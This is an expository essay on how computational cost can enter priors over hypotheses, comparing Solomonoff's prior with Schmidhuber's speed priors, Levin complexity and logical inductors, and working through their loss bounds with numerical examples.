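# Computational cost in a prior over hypotheses: time-penalised Solomonoff priors and logical inductors

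## Solomonoff induction and the running time it ignores

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It applies to any data that can be written as zeros and ones, and it treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints the data. Shorter programs have higher prior probability. As data arrive, programs whose output doesn't match are eliminated, and the remaining programs determine the probability of the next digit. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, defined the prior probability of a sequence by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer) print it. The paper contained few rigorous results, and the mathematician Leonid Levin supplied the exact framework some years later.

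The Solomonoff prior weights a program by its length and ignores its running time. Two programs with the same number of bits get the same weight, even if one prints the data at once and the other needs longer than the age of the universe. Some people regard this as a defect and have proposed different remedies. Speed priors lower the weight of slow programs. Logical inductors limit the reasoner's computation and put no such penalty on what it reasons about. Choosing between these remedies requires knowing how the original theory treats computation and where it leaves it out.

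### Hypotheses as programs

Solomonoff induction uses a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program, as the language for writing hypotheses. The usual choice reads its input one bit at a time from left to right and writes digits as it goes, without ever erasing one. Lang explains in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* how such a machine can imitate every other machine of its type. The first part of the input describes the machine to imitate, in a code that marks its own end, and the rest serves as that machine's input. A hypothesis can therefore involve chance. For example, the input can start with a description of a biased coin, and the bits after it supply the randomness for the tosses.

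Now let fair coin flips supply the whole input. The Solomonoff prior, M, gives a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A particular program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(-|p|), so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(-|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where a program counts once and its longer continuations do not count again. To predict, one conditions on the data: the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

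Suppose the data so far are the ten digits 0101010101, and only two programs still fit them (on a real universal machine there would be infinitely many). One program has 10 bits and prints 01 over and over. The other has 15 bits and prints 01 five times, then ones for ever. Their weights are 2^(-10) = 1/1024 and 2^(-15) = 1/32768, a ratio of 32 to 1, and M(x) is their sum, 33/32768. The shorter program prints a 0 next and the longer program prints a 1, so M gives 0 a probability of 32/33, about 97 per cent. If the next digit is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one has all the remaining weight.

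If we replace the 10-bit program with another 10-bit program that prints the same digits but does a trillion steps of pointless work before each one, the odds are still 32 to 1. The running time t(p, x), which is the number of steps p takes to print x on the chosen machine, does not appear in the sum. Any program that prints all of x in a finite number of steps contributes its full 2^(-|p|).

Some programs print x and then nothing more. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than the probability of x. M is therefore a semimeasure, which is an assignment that allows this shortfall.

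### What dominance buys

One prior dominates another if it always gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives. M dominates every computable probability distribution over sequences. If k bits are enough to describe a source μ to the universal machine, a coin-flip input begins with those k bits with probability 2^(-k). Such inputs alone contribute 2^(-k)·μ(x) to M(x), so M(x) ≥ 2^(-k)·μ(x) for every x.

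Error can be measured by logarithmic loss. A forecast that gave probability q to the digit that came up has a loss of log2(1/q) bits, which is zero if the forecast was certain and correct, one if it was fifty-fifty, and large if it was confident and wrong. Over a whole string x, the losses of M add up to log2(1/M(x)). By the inequality above, this total exceeds the loss of someone who knew μ from the start by at most k bits, however long the string. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves this in general, for each individual sequence and not only on average. In the small example, suppose the 15-bit program is the true one. The loss is then 9.96 bits over the first ten digits, 5.04 bits on the surprising eleventh, and zero afterwards. The total is 15 bits, the length of the program.

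Similar results hold for other measures of error. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff showed fourteen years after his first paper that the total mean squared distance between his predictions and the true probabilities never exceeds the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution, the length of its shortest description. Because this total stays finite over an endless sequence, the individual errors must tend to zero. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that if a predictor that knows the source makes E errors, M can be expected to make E plus a number of the order of √E.

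The constant can be large. If a source's shortest description has a million bits, M may incur a million bits of loss before its forecasts become accurate. The choice of universal machine also shifts these constants, and Sterkenburg points out that a given sequence's complexities on two machines can differ by any amount. But none of these bounds has a term for running time. A source that takes 2^1000 steps to produce each digit is as easy for M to learn as a fast source with a description of the same length.

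Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains M's reliability. The same family of priors can be defined by feeding the machine from other continuous computable distributions instead of fair coin flips, which removes the link between length and weight, and the proof of reliability relies on dominance. This seems right about the long run, although the weights still determine which sources M learns with little error and which with much more. If so, a prior doesn't need the weights 2^(-|p|) to be reliable, and the main question about one that penalises running time is which sources it still dominates, and with what constant.

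### Why nobody can compute M

Leike and Hutter describe how to approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(-|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. The running total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). But the procedure does not show how close the total is, because no general method can tell whether a program that has not yet printed all of x ever will. Forecasts are harder to approximate. A forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of its numerator and denominator both rise over time, so the estimated ratio can move in either direction and a later value may be no better than an earlier one.

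No procedure can compute the forecasts of M. Suppose one could. Then a short additional routine could use it to print a sequence, computing the probability that the next digit is 1 and printing 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. M gives each digit of this sequence a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first n digits a probability of at most 2^(-n). But the routine and the procedure it uses together form a program of fixed length, say 300 bits, and M must give whatever that program prints a probability of at least 2^(-300). The two bounds contradict each other at the 301st digit.

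The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this type in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction, and Sterkenburg bases his assessment of Solomonoff's theory on it. A universal method of prediction should be computable and should pick up every computable pattern, but no method can meet both requirements. Sterkenburg's earlier book-length study, *Universal Prediction* (2018), distinguishes two senses of "universal": predicting not much worse than someone who knew the mechanism behind the data, and predicting not much worse than any other possible method. If the possible methods are the computable ones, M is not among them. M is universal in the first sense for all computable sources, but so is a plain mixture of all computable distributions, which leaks no probability.

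Defenders of the theory usually answer that M is an ideal, in Solomonoff's words a "gold standard", and that practical methods approximate it by limiting what M leaves unlimited, above all the number of computation steps. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation to M for a suitable choice of machine and limits. A computable approximation at any finite stage also lacks the universal reliability for which people valued M. This is a strong objection to the hope that M could guide the search for a practical method. For running time in particular, a limit on steps is a decision about how to treat slow hypotheses, and the definition of M gives no reason to choose one limit over another.

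### The cost of the world and the cost of the reasoner

People often conflate the number of computational steps that a hypothesised process takes to generate the data with the number that a reasoner takes to form a belief about the data. Either number can be large while the other is small.

A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion, one at a time, and prints the last digit of the sum needs about a trillion steps, but a reasoner who knows the formula n(n+1)/2 can find that digit with one multiplication. The reasoner's task can also be harder than the program's. A program can quickly multiply two large primes and print the product, but nobody knows a fast method for recovering the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. The number of possible programs adds to the reasoner's work. There are more than a trillion strings of 40 bits, so trying each one as a program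 would take a great many steps even if every program ran for only a few.

M does not account for the computation the world requires, because t(p, x) does not appear in the sum. It also leaves out the reasoner's computation, because its use assumes that anyone who evaluates the sum already knows, for every program, whether its output begins with x. This assumption is called logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one knows.

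Ordinary probability theory makes the same assumption. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose algorithm is known but whose output is uncertain. The output might depend on a coin toss one did not see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which one has not had time to work out. One can resolve the uncertainty about π just by thinking for longer, whereas resolving the uncertainty about the coin requires an observation.

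The laws of probability rule out that second kind of doubt, because they require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since any statement implies every mathematical truth, and a reasoner who obeys the laws must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Similarly, under M, given a complete program, what it prints has probability 1 and everything else has probability 0, even if the reasoner would not exist long enough to see the output. Changing the prior weights would not make room for this doubt. A reasoner who gave slow programs less weight would think them less likely to be true, but would still, by assumption, know exactly what they print.

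Real reasoners, by contrast, have what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of their own beliefs. They cannot eliminate it, because those beliefs have more logical implications than any real reasoner could hold.

### Where cost can enter

The most direct way to account for running time is to change the weight of each hypothesis. Speed priors do this by replacing 2^(-|p|) with a quantity that also falls as the running time t(p, x) grows. Slow programs stay in the sum but count for less. The penalty applies to the computation needed to run the world that a program describes.

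One can also restrict the hypotheses to programs that stay within a limit on the number of steps. A common limit is polynomial time, which means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n^2 steps needs 10,000 of them, while a method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. A version of Putnam's argument applies here too. One can use any polynomial-time forecasting method to build a sequence that is also computable in polynomial time but on which the method fails. A method that learns every polynomial-time sequence must therefore take more than polynomial time itself.

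Another approach is to limit the reasoner and the critics who test the reasoner's beliefs. The classical argument for obeying the laws of probability is that someone whose degrees of belief break them will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But as Garrabrant and colleagues note, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, a bookmaker can sell such bets to anyone who doesn't know some logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet this standard. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) therefore weaken the critic. They ask for a computable procedure, called a logical inductor, that prices mathematical statements so that no betting strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits at limited risk. This requirement limits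 the bettors but not the number of steps that the world may take.

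## Ways to charge a hypothesis for its running time

A prior can exclude slow programs or only lower their weight. Either way, someone has to choose the time limit or how steeply the weight falls with running time, and that choice can change the odds between two explanations of the same data by a factor of a trillion.

### A fixed time limit

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Printing n digits takes at least n steps, so a constant limit would rule out all long data. The limit therefore usually depends on the length of the data. *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) follows this convention, which comes from the computer scientist Michael Sipser. If the limit is n^2, a program has 10,000 steps for 100 digits and a million for 1,000. A prior with such a limit keeps the weights 2^(-|p|) but leaves out any program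 that exceeds the limit for some n.

The limit on running time determines which regularities a reasoner can recognise. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, trace how the shortest admissible program changes as the limit rises. The fastest program that produces a string x is "return x", a lookup table that contains the data and copies them out, so it is slightly longer than the data. A looser limit leaves time for shorter programs that compute the data from a rule, and the minimum length falls in steps until it reaches the Kolmogorov complexity of x. For some strings, which the physicist Charles Bennett called logically deep, much of the fall comes only at very long running times. A short program can compute a million digits of π, but if the limit leaves time only for copying, no known program that meets it is shorter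 than the lookup table, and the digits look random.

Vovk (1989), in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, studied prediction for sequences whose generating mechanism is "sufficiently simple", where simplicity includes a time limit. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes the construction, which uses two functions, α and γ. A source is (α, γ)-simple if a universal machine can compute the probability of any string of n digits in at most γ(n) steps, reading only α(n) bits of the source's description. With γ(n) = n^3 and α(n) = 10·log2(n), for example, the machine has a billion steps for a string of 1,000 digits and may read about 100 bits. Vovk proved that if α is logarithmic, γ is polynomial and both are quick to compute, then a single polynomial-time predictor can predict sequences from every (α, γ)-simple source.

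Filan and colleagues object that the choice of α and γ is arbitrary and permanently limits the predictor. For any polynomial γ, many larger polynomials allow sources that the predictor cannot handle. The objection is fair if the limit is meant to determine which hypotheses deserve belief. It is hard to see why a source that needs n^3 steps should be a serious candidate while one that needs n^3.1 steps has probability zero, which no amount of data can raise. The objection is weaker as a criticism of Vovk's predictor, because the polynomial-time version of Putnam's argument shows that every fast predictor fails on some source.

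*Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* uses a measure, introduced by John Hitchcock and N. V. Vinodchandran, that avoids choosing one polynomial time limit by considering all of them. For each limit, one finds how many bits of program per digit an infinite sequence requires in the long run, then takes the greatest lower bound of these rates. The measure describes the infinite sequence as a whole, and doesn't give odds between two particular programs after a thousand digits.

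### Levin search

A graded charge must specify how to weigh a program's length in bits against its running time in steps. The usual weighting comes from a search method that Levin published in 1973. The method applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a large number, when we don't know which program will work or how long it will take. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program p about 2^(-|p|) of the total time, where |p| is the program's length in bits. A program that needs t steps therefore finishes by the time the whole search has taken about 2^|p|·t steps.

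Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the resulting guarantee that the universal search takes at most 2^L times as long as the best solver for a task, where L is the length of that solver's description in bits. This factor is the same for every instance of the task, but for a 100-bit solver it is about 10^30.

The base-2 logarithm of 2^|p|·t is |p| + log2(t). Filan and colleagues call this quantity the Kt-cost of the computation, and the Levin complexity Kt(x) is its smallest value over all programs that print x. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a Kt-cost of 30, and the search reaches its output after roughly 2^30 steps, about a billion. A 21-bit program that takes 512 steps has the same Kt-cost. Adding one bit to a program's length doubles the search time, as does doubling its running time, so each change adds 1 to the Kt-cost.

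K^t fixes a time limit in advance and minimises only the program's length, whereas Kt needs no such limit. Researchers still use both. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines them, along with variants in which the machine also receives a random string.

### FAST, GUESS and the first speed prior

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) adapts Levin's search into an algorithm called FAST, which runs every program and prints its output without checking whether it solves a problem. In phase i, FAST executes 2^(i-|p|) instructions of each program p of at most i bits.

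In phase 1 the two one-bit programs get one step each. In phase 2 they get two steps each, and the four two-bit programs get one. In phase 3 one-bit programs get four steps, two-bit programs get two and three-bit programs get one. Each phase reruns the programs from the beginning, which wastes little because the later phases are so much longer. Filan and colleagues count i·2^i steps in phase i, so a late phase takes slightly more than twice as many steps as the one before. A program p that needs t(p, x) steps to print x does so in phase i exactly when |p| + log2 t(p, x) ≤ i. A three-bit program that needs four steps therefore first prints x in phase 5.

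Schmidhuber calls FAST the most efficient way of computing everything, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine. A cruder scheme, which he calls SIMPLE, gives every second step to the first program on a list, every second remaining step to the next program, and so on. SIMPLE also computes each string as fast as the string's best program does, up to a constant factor, but that factor can be much larger. About a million programs are shorter than 20 bits, so a 20-bit program comes about a million places down a list in order of length. SIMPLE therefore slows it by a factor of about 2^1,000,000, compared with a factor on the order of 2^20 for FAST.

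To turn this procedure into a prior, Schmidhuber adds a postulate. The total probability of all data that the most efficient way of computing everything cannot produce within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Since each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the previous one, each should get about half the probability. The speed prior that results is

S_Fast(x) is the sum over all phases i of 2^(-i) times the sum of 2^(-|p|) over the programs p that print x in phase i.

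Schmidhuber motivates the postulate by comparing it with M. The phases of FAST approximate M(x) from below, but no computable rule identifies a phase at which the approximation is complete. He regards using M as essentially the same as running FAST up to a random phase, drawn from a distribution that gives probability zero to every phase whose number can be computed. He thinks this is backwards, because the phases that would use unlimited resources should have probability zero instead. This argument will convince someone who regards the data as the output of a computation with limited resources, as Schmidhuber does for the history of the universe. Someone who uses programs only as a language for describing patterns has less reason to accept it.

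A sampling procedure called GUESS makes the definition concrete. It tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, then sets a time budget of 2^i steps, where i is the number of tosses. Next it runs a universal machine. Whenever the machine needs an input bit, GUESS tosses the coin to supply it and halves the budget. It stops when the number of steps exceeds the budget. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe the same idea with a monkey at a keyboard, which must type a maximum running time before the program.

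We can calculate a single program's weight from GUESS. Program p reads |p| bits, which shrinks its budget to 2^(i-|p|), so it finishes its t steps only if i is at least |p| + log2(t). The probability that i is that large is about 2^(-|p|)/t. The coin must also produce the bits of p, which has probability 2^(-|p|). Multiplying the two gives 2^(-2|p|)/t, and Filan and colleagues prove that S_Fast(x) equals the sum of these terms up to a constant factor. For the three-bit program that needs four steps, the definition gives exactly 1/128 and the formula gives 1/256.

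Every run of GUESS stops, but the average running time is infinite. A budget of 2^i steps has probability 2^(-i), so each of the infinitely many values of i adds one step to the average.

### Counting length once

The length of a program enters S_Fast twice: a longer program must wait for a later phase, and within that phase it has a smaller weight. Filan and colleagues propose a variant that counts length once:

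S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(-|p|)/t(p, x) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Under S_Kt, a program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its Kt-cost. Like S_Fast, S_Kt gives phase i the factor 2^(-i), but it counts every program that finishes in the phase equally.

S_Kt also satisfies a form of Schmidhuber's postulate, with time measured by each program's own steps. All the data that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. Every program that prints any of these data runs for more than t steps, so its term is below 2^(-|p|)/t. None of these programs is the beginning of another, so their weights 2^(-|p|) add up to at most 1 and their terms add up to at most 1/t.

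We can compare the priors on two programs that print the same data. The first is 100 bits long and takes 2^60 steps, which is about 37 years at a billion steps per second. The second is 140 bits long and takes 2^20 steps, which is about a millisecond at the same speed.

| Prior | 100 bits, 2^60 steps | 140 bits, 2^20 steps | Odds for the shorter program |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(-100) | 2^(-140) | 2^40 to 1 |
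| S_Kt | 2^(-160) | 2^(-160) | 1 to 1 |
| S_Fast | 2^(-260) | 2^(-300) | 2^40 to 1 |

Under M the shorter program is about a trillion times as probable, and its 37-year running time makes no difference. Under S_Kt the two programs are equally probable, because the shorter one's 40-bit advantage in length exactly offsets its 40 extra doublings of running time. Under S_Fast the shorter program is again about a trillion times as probable. A program's weight under S_Fast is the product of its weights under M and S_Kt, so S_Fast gives the same odds as M whenever S_Kt gives even odds.

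If two programs have equal length and one runs twice as long, both speed priors give the slower one half the weight of the other. To make up for one extra bit of length, a program must be twice as fast under S_Kt but four times as fast under S_Fast. S_Fast, which introduced the speed penalty, is therefore more tolerant of slow, short programs. Counting length twice also weakens the provable results about S_Fast when the data involve chance.

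### Why the charge is logarithmic

Both priors give a program that runs for t steps a penalty of log2(t) bits. The penalty is about 20 bits for a million steps and about 30 for a billion. One reason for this rate is that in Levin search, doubling a program's running time lengthens the search as much as adding one bit to the program's length.

For a large time limit t, the penalty of log2(t) bits is more than is needed to write the limit down. GUESS specifies the exponent i by tossing a coin i times, which is a wasteful code. A compact code could specify the same exponent in about 2·log2(i) bits, which would reduce the penalty for a billion steps from 30 bits to about 10. The extra bits reflect an assumption that large computations are improbable.

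A penalty much steeper than the logarithmic one would stop the prior from learning. Suppose the penalty is one bit per step, and compare a 100-bit law that takes n^2 steps to compute n digits with an n-bit lookup table that takes n steps. At 1,000 digits, the law's length and penalty total 1,000,100 bits and the table's total 2,000, so the prior favours the table. With the logarithmic penalty, the totals are about 120 bits for the law and 1,010 for the table.

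A lookup table is also useless for prediction. For every table that ends in 0 there is an equally long and equally fast one that ends in 1, so a prior with most of its weight on tables gives the next digit a probability of about one half, whatever pattern the data have shown. Tables can outweigh a law even when the charge is less steep than one bit per step. If the charge is √t, a law that takes n^3 steps for n digits has a total penalty of about 31,700 bits after 1,000 digits, compared with about 1,030 for the table.

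According to a general condition from Filan and colleagues, a prior can learn a source if it never gives the data less than the source's own probability divided by some factor that grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of digits. If the factor could grow as fast as 2^n, a prior of fair coin flips would qualify, even though it predicts nothing, because it gives every string of n digits a probability of 2^(-n), which is never less than the true probability divided by 2^n. Measured in bits, the penalty for running time must therefore grow more slowly than the number of digits. The logarithmic penalty meets this condition for every polynomial running time, because it is k·log2(n) bits for a program that takes n^k steps. For a program whose running time doubles with each digit, the penalty grows by one bit per digit, which is as much as a table needs to store that digit.

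Other penalties besides the logarithm meet the condition. Its square would also work for polynomial-time sources. A program that takes n^3 steps to output n digits would have a penalty of about 3,600 bits after a million digits, far less than the million bits needed to store them in a table. Penalties smaller than log2(t) also meet the condition, as does M, which has no time penalty. The need to learn therefore sets only an upper limit on the penalty, and the specific rate of one bit per doubling of running time is based on Levin search or Schmidhuber's postulate.

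### How the charge grows as data arrive

As long as two deterministic programs keep predicting the data correctly, their relative odds stay fixed under M but can change under a speed prior. This is because t(p, x), the time program p needs to print all the data x so far, grows with every digit.

Suppose two programs of the same length print n digits, one in n steps and the other in n^2. The running-time penalty is log2(n) bits for the linear program and 2·log2(n) bits for the quadratic one. The difference is log2(n) bits, which is about 10 bits after a thousand digits, 20 after a million and 30 after a billion. If the quadratic program is instead 80 bits long and the linear one 100, the quadratic program has more weight under S_Kt until about a million digits, when the two weights are equal. S_Fast counts the 20-bit difference in length twice, so the quadratic program has more weight for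 about a trillion digits.

During all this time the two programs may have printed exactly the same digits. The slower one's odds have then fallen from a million to one in its favour to even, without any evidence against it. This is strange if a prior is a fixed degree of belief in each hypothesis, which only evidence should change. It makes more sense if we think of the prior in terms of GUESS, where each further digit is another chance for the time budget to run out. A program that takes n steps to print n digits loses one hundredth of its weight between digit 99 and digit 100, and neither continuation receives the lost weight. This is partly why both speed priors are semimeasures.

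Schmidhuber proved for S_Fast, and Filan and colleagues for S_Kt, that in the limit only the fastest programs matter. Suppose some program prints the first n digits of an infinite sequence within f(n) steps for every n, and take any function g(n) that grows faster than f(n), so that f(n)/g(n) tends to zero. Then the combined weight of all programs that take at least g(n) steps, divided by the combined weight of those that take at most f(n), also tends to zero.

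The proof compares the total weights of the slow and fast programs under S_Kt. The slow programs have a total weight of at most 1/g(n), because S_Kt divides each slow program's 2^(-|p|) by at least g(n), and the 2^(-|p|) terms add up to at most 1. The fast programs include q, so their total weight is at least 2^(-|q|)/f(n). The ratio of slow to fast is therefore at most 2^|q|·f(n)/g(n), where 2^|q| is a constant.

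That constant can delay the limit for a very long time. If q has 100 bits and runs in linear time, the bound on quadratic programs is 2^100/n, which is uninformative until the data are about 10^30 digits long. A particular quadratic program may fall behind much earlier, as the 80-bit program did after a million digits, but the theorem does not guarantee this. "Fastest" also refers only to the rate of growth. A program that is always a thousand times slower than its rival incurs a one-time penalty of about 10 bits, however long the data become.

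Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a search that has found shorter and shorter descriptions of some data, and ask how probable another breakthrough is. Under M, the probability roughly halves with each further bit of complexity searched without success. Under the speed prior, which they call the most "conservative" of the three they study (the third depends only on the length of the data), it is close to zero from the start. Someone who holds the speed prior therefore has little reason to expect a deeper law, one that takes longer to compute, behind a known one. They add that this result is partly an artefact of the immense running times in their analysis, and that expected progress declines more gradually with realistic ones.

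### Which machine counts the steps

Changing the universal machine lengthens every program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter. Running time depends more on the choice of machine. Filan and colleagues assume only that their universal machine can imitate any other with polynomial overhead, so t steps on one machine may become t^2 or t^3 on another. For example, a Turing machine with a single work tape can need about t^2 steps to imitate t steps of a two-tape machine, because its head must move back and forth between distant parts of the tape.

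The logarithm of t^2 is 2·log2(t), so squaring the running time doubles the charge. If the running times in the comparison above become 2^120 and 2^40, and we ignore the interpreter because it adds the same length to both programs, the shorter program costs 220 bits under S_Kt and the longer one 180. The two were tied before, and the odds are now a trillion to one for the longer program. Under S_Fast both cost 320 bits, so they are now tied, where the odds had been a trillion to one for the shorter program. The odds change even though the programs and the data they print stay the same. A machine that slowed only one of the programs would shift the odds by a different amount.

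Schmidhuber remarks that if the universe were a sample from GUESS on some unknown machine, an estimate based on our own machine would not be essentially different. That is true if each machine can simulate the other with only a constant-factor slowdown. If the slowdown is polynomial, the ratio between a program's weights on the two machines can grow without limit as the program's running time grows. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also notes that description length under limits on time and memory "lacks the universal properties" of the unlimited version.

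Changing the machine has little effect on long-run learning, because a polynomial running time raised to a power is still polynomial, so the penalty still grows like log2(n). The odds between two specific hypotheses are much more sensitive to the machine, so anyone who uses a speed prior to compare them has to justify the choice of machine as well as the choice of penalty.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber avoid the problem by measuring running times on the scale of the Busy Beaver function, BB(k), the largest number of steps that a program of k bits can take and still halt. BB grows faster than any computable function, so on its scale the difference between t and t^2 is negligible. They value this independence from the choice of computer because it is hard to justify calling any one computer the most basic. But they concede that most of the running times in question are physically unrealisable.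 The scale does not distinguish a millisecond from 37 years, the kind of difference that a speed prior is supposed to reflect.

### Running a program and finding it

All these charges apply to the computation that produces the data and leave out the reasoner's work of discovering the program.

Pseudorandom generators show that a hypothesis can be much harder to find than to run. A generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can tell apart from coin flips, except with negligible probability. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. Suppose a generator program of 2,000 bits, with a 256-bit seed, prints a million digits in 2^30 steps. Its Kt-cost is 2,286 bits, while a lookup table's is more than a million, so S_Kt gives the generator far more weight. A reasoner who knows the program but not the seed may still have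 to try up to 2^256 seeds to find the right one.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider only models that can both draw a sample and compute the probability of any given string within a time limit T. Among these, they choose the model that minimises the sum of its own length in bits and the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The chosen model's length is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer limited to time T can extract from the data. The expected encoding length is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that observer.

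Finzi and colleagues prove that for the output of a pseudorandom generator and a polynomial time limit, the time-bounded entropy is almost equal to the full length of the output and the epiplexity is almost constant, so the million digits are noise to an observer with that limit. By contrast, K^t with a polynomial limit is at most the length of the seed plus a constant, and they point out that Levin complexity, Kt, stays similarly low. The measures differ because K^t and Kt require a program that can print the string quickly once it has the seed, whereas epiplexity requires a model that can quickly evaluate a string without being told the seed. Epiplexity also uses a fixed time limit T, so it too leaves open where to set that limit.

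A hard limit on programs' running time does not make the prior easy to evaluate either. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) reports that the probabilities of a time-bounded universal distribution are efficiently computable, roughly speaking, only if one-way functions do not exist. Modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The paper's learning method therefore draws approximate samples from the distribution instead of computing its probabilities.

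## What a time-penalised prior can still learn, and what it costs to run

S_Kt keeps most of Solomonoff's results when the source of the data is quick to compute. On such a source, S_Kt's extra loss over n digits grows only like log(n), while M's stays below a constant. But S_Kt never learns some very slow sources that M learns after finitely many errors, so the common claim that Solomonoff's results mostly survive a time penalty fails for those sources.

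*The New AI* derives the first loss bound for a speed prior, but only for data drawn from another prior, S′, that the speed prior dominates. Anyone who relies on this bound must assume that the world favours fast computations. Filan and colleagues dropped that assumption and proved bounds for sources that are quick to compute, whatever process selected them.

### Sequences without randomness

Suppose a program p prints x, the first n digits of a sequence, in t(n) steps. The sum that defines S_Kt(x) includes the term 2^(-|p|)/t(n) and has no negative terms, so S_Kt(x) is at least that large. The total logarithmic loss of S_Kt on x is -log2 S_Kt(x), which is therefore at most |p| + log2 t(n) bits, compared with a bound of |p| bits under M.

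The difference arises because S_Kt divides p's weight by its running time, which grows with every digit. If p takes n^2 steps to output n digits, the extra loss is 2·log2(n) bits, or about 40 bits after a million digits.

Filan and colleagues use a bound from Hutter's earlier work to convert logarithmic loss into other kinds of loss. The bound applies to every loss function with values between 0 and 1, for a predictor that always chooses the forecast with the lowest expected loss under its prior S. If the sequence x is deterministic and correct forecasts have zero loss, the total loss is at most 2·ln(1/S(x)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

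For a 100-bit program that runs for n^2 steps, with n equal to one million, 1/S(x) under S_Kt is at most 2^100·10^12. The natural logarithm of this is 69.3 + 27.6 = 96.9, and the bound is twice that, about 194. Under M the running time does not count, and the bound is about 139. Under S_Fast the length counts twice, and the bound is about 333. These figures ignore machine constants.

If the only loss is one point per wrong digit, a simpler argument gives smaller bounds. When the predictor names the wrong digit, its prior gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so each error adds at least one bit of logarithmic loss. The number of errors therefore cannot exceed the total logarithmic loss in bits.

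| Prior | Bound for any loss between 0 and 1 | Bound on the number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| M | 139 | 100 |
| S_Kt | 194 | 139 |
| S_Fast | 333 | 239 |

All these numbers are small compared with a million forecasts. In the middle column, the time penalty adds 55 to the bound, and counting length twice adds another 139. The effect of the time penalty grows slowly with the amount of data. After a trillion digits, the bound for S_Kt is 249, while the bound for M is still 139. Switching to a machine that squared the running time would also raise the million-digit bound for S_Kt to 249.

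### Sources that involve chance

The main theorem of Filan and colleagues also covers random sources. It requires the source μ to be estimable in polynomial time, which means that some function ν gives every string at least a fixed positive constant times the probability μ gives it. A machine must be able to compute ν's values exactly, as fractions, in polynomial time.

The first step of the proof is to construct a machine that turns fair coin flips into data with the probabilities ν. The machine treats its input bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and assigns each output string x an interval of width ν(x). It reads bits until they confine the number to one of these intervals, then prints the corresponding digit. Suppose the first digit is 0 with probability 3/4. The interval for 0 runs from 0 to 0.75, and the interval for 1 covers the rest. An input that begins with 0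 is below 0.5, so the machine prints 0 after one bit. An input that begins with 10 lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so the machine again prints 0. If the input begins with 11, it prints 1. The total probability of printing 0 is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, as required.

Every interval contains a binary interval (all numbers that begin with the same given bits) at least a quarter as wide. Some input of at most log2(1/ν(x)) + 2 bits therefore makes the machine print x, and this bound is small when x is probable.

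The machine prints n digits in time polynomial in n. At each digit it computes ν for the two possible continuations, which makes 2n calculations, each in polynomial time. It also takes time to read each input bit, but the number of bits it reads is at most polynomial in n, because a polynomial-time computation of ν cannot write down a fraction with a longer denominator than that.

The universal machine can imitate this machine. The imitation requires a description of fixed length and makes the computation slower by at most a polynomial. If we keep only the term for the shortest input that prints x and discard the rest of the sum, we get

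S_Kt(x) ≥ μ(x)/g(n), for some polynomial g.

M satisfies the same inequality with a constant in place of g(n). The logarithm of a polynomial in n grows like log(n), so the expected extra log loss of S_Kt, compared with a predictor that knows μ, is at most of order log(n).

Let L be the expected loss of a predictor that knows μ, and let D be the expected extra logarithmic loss of S_Kt in natural units. Hutter's bound, the last step of the proof, limits the extra loss of the S_Kt predictor to 2D + 2√(L·D). The second term is zero if the source involves no randomness. In general L is at most n, so the extra loss grows no faster than √(n·log n), and the extra loss per digit tends to zero.

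Suppose a source again has a 100-bit description and takes n^2 steps, but is random enough that even someone who knows the source mispredicts one digit in ten, or about 100,000 in a million. If we ignore constants, the bound allows M about 5,400 additional errors and S_Kt about 6,400. Randomness in the source makes the guarantees for both priors much looser, but the time penalty still adds only about 1,000 errors to the bound.

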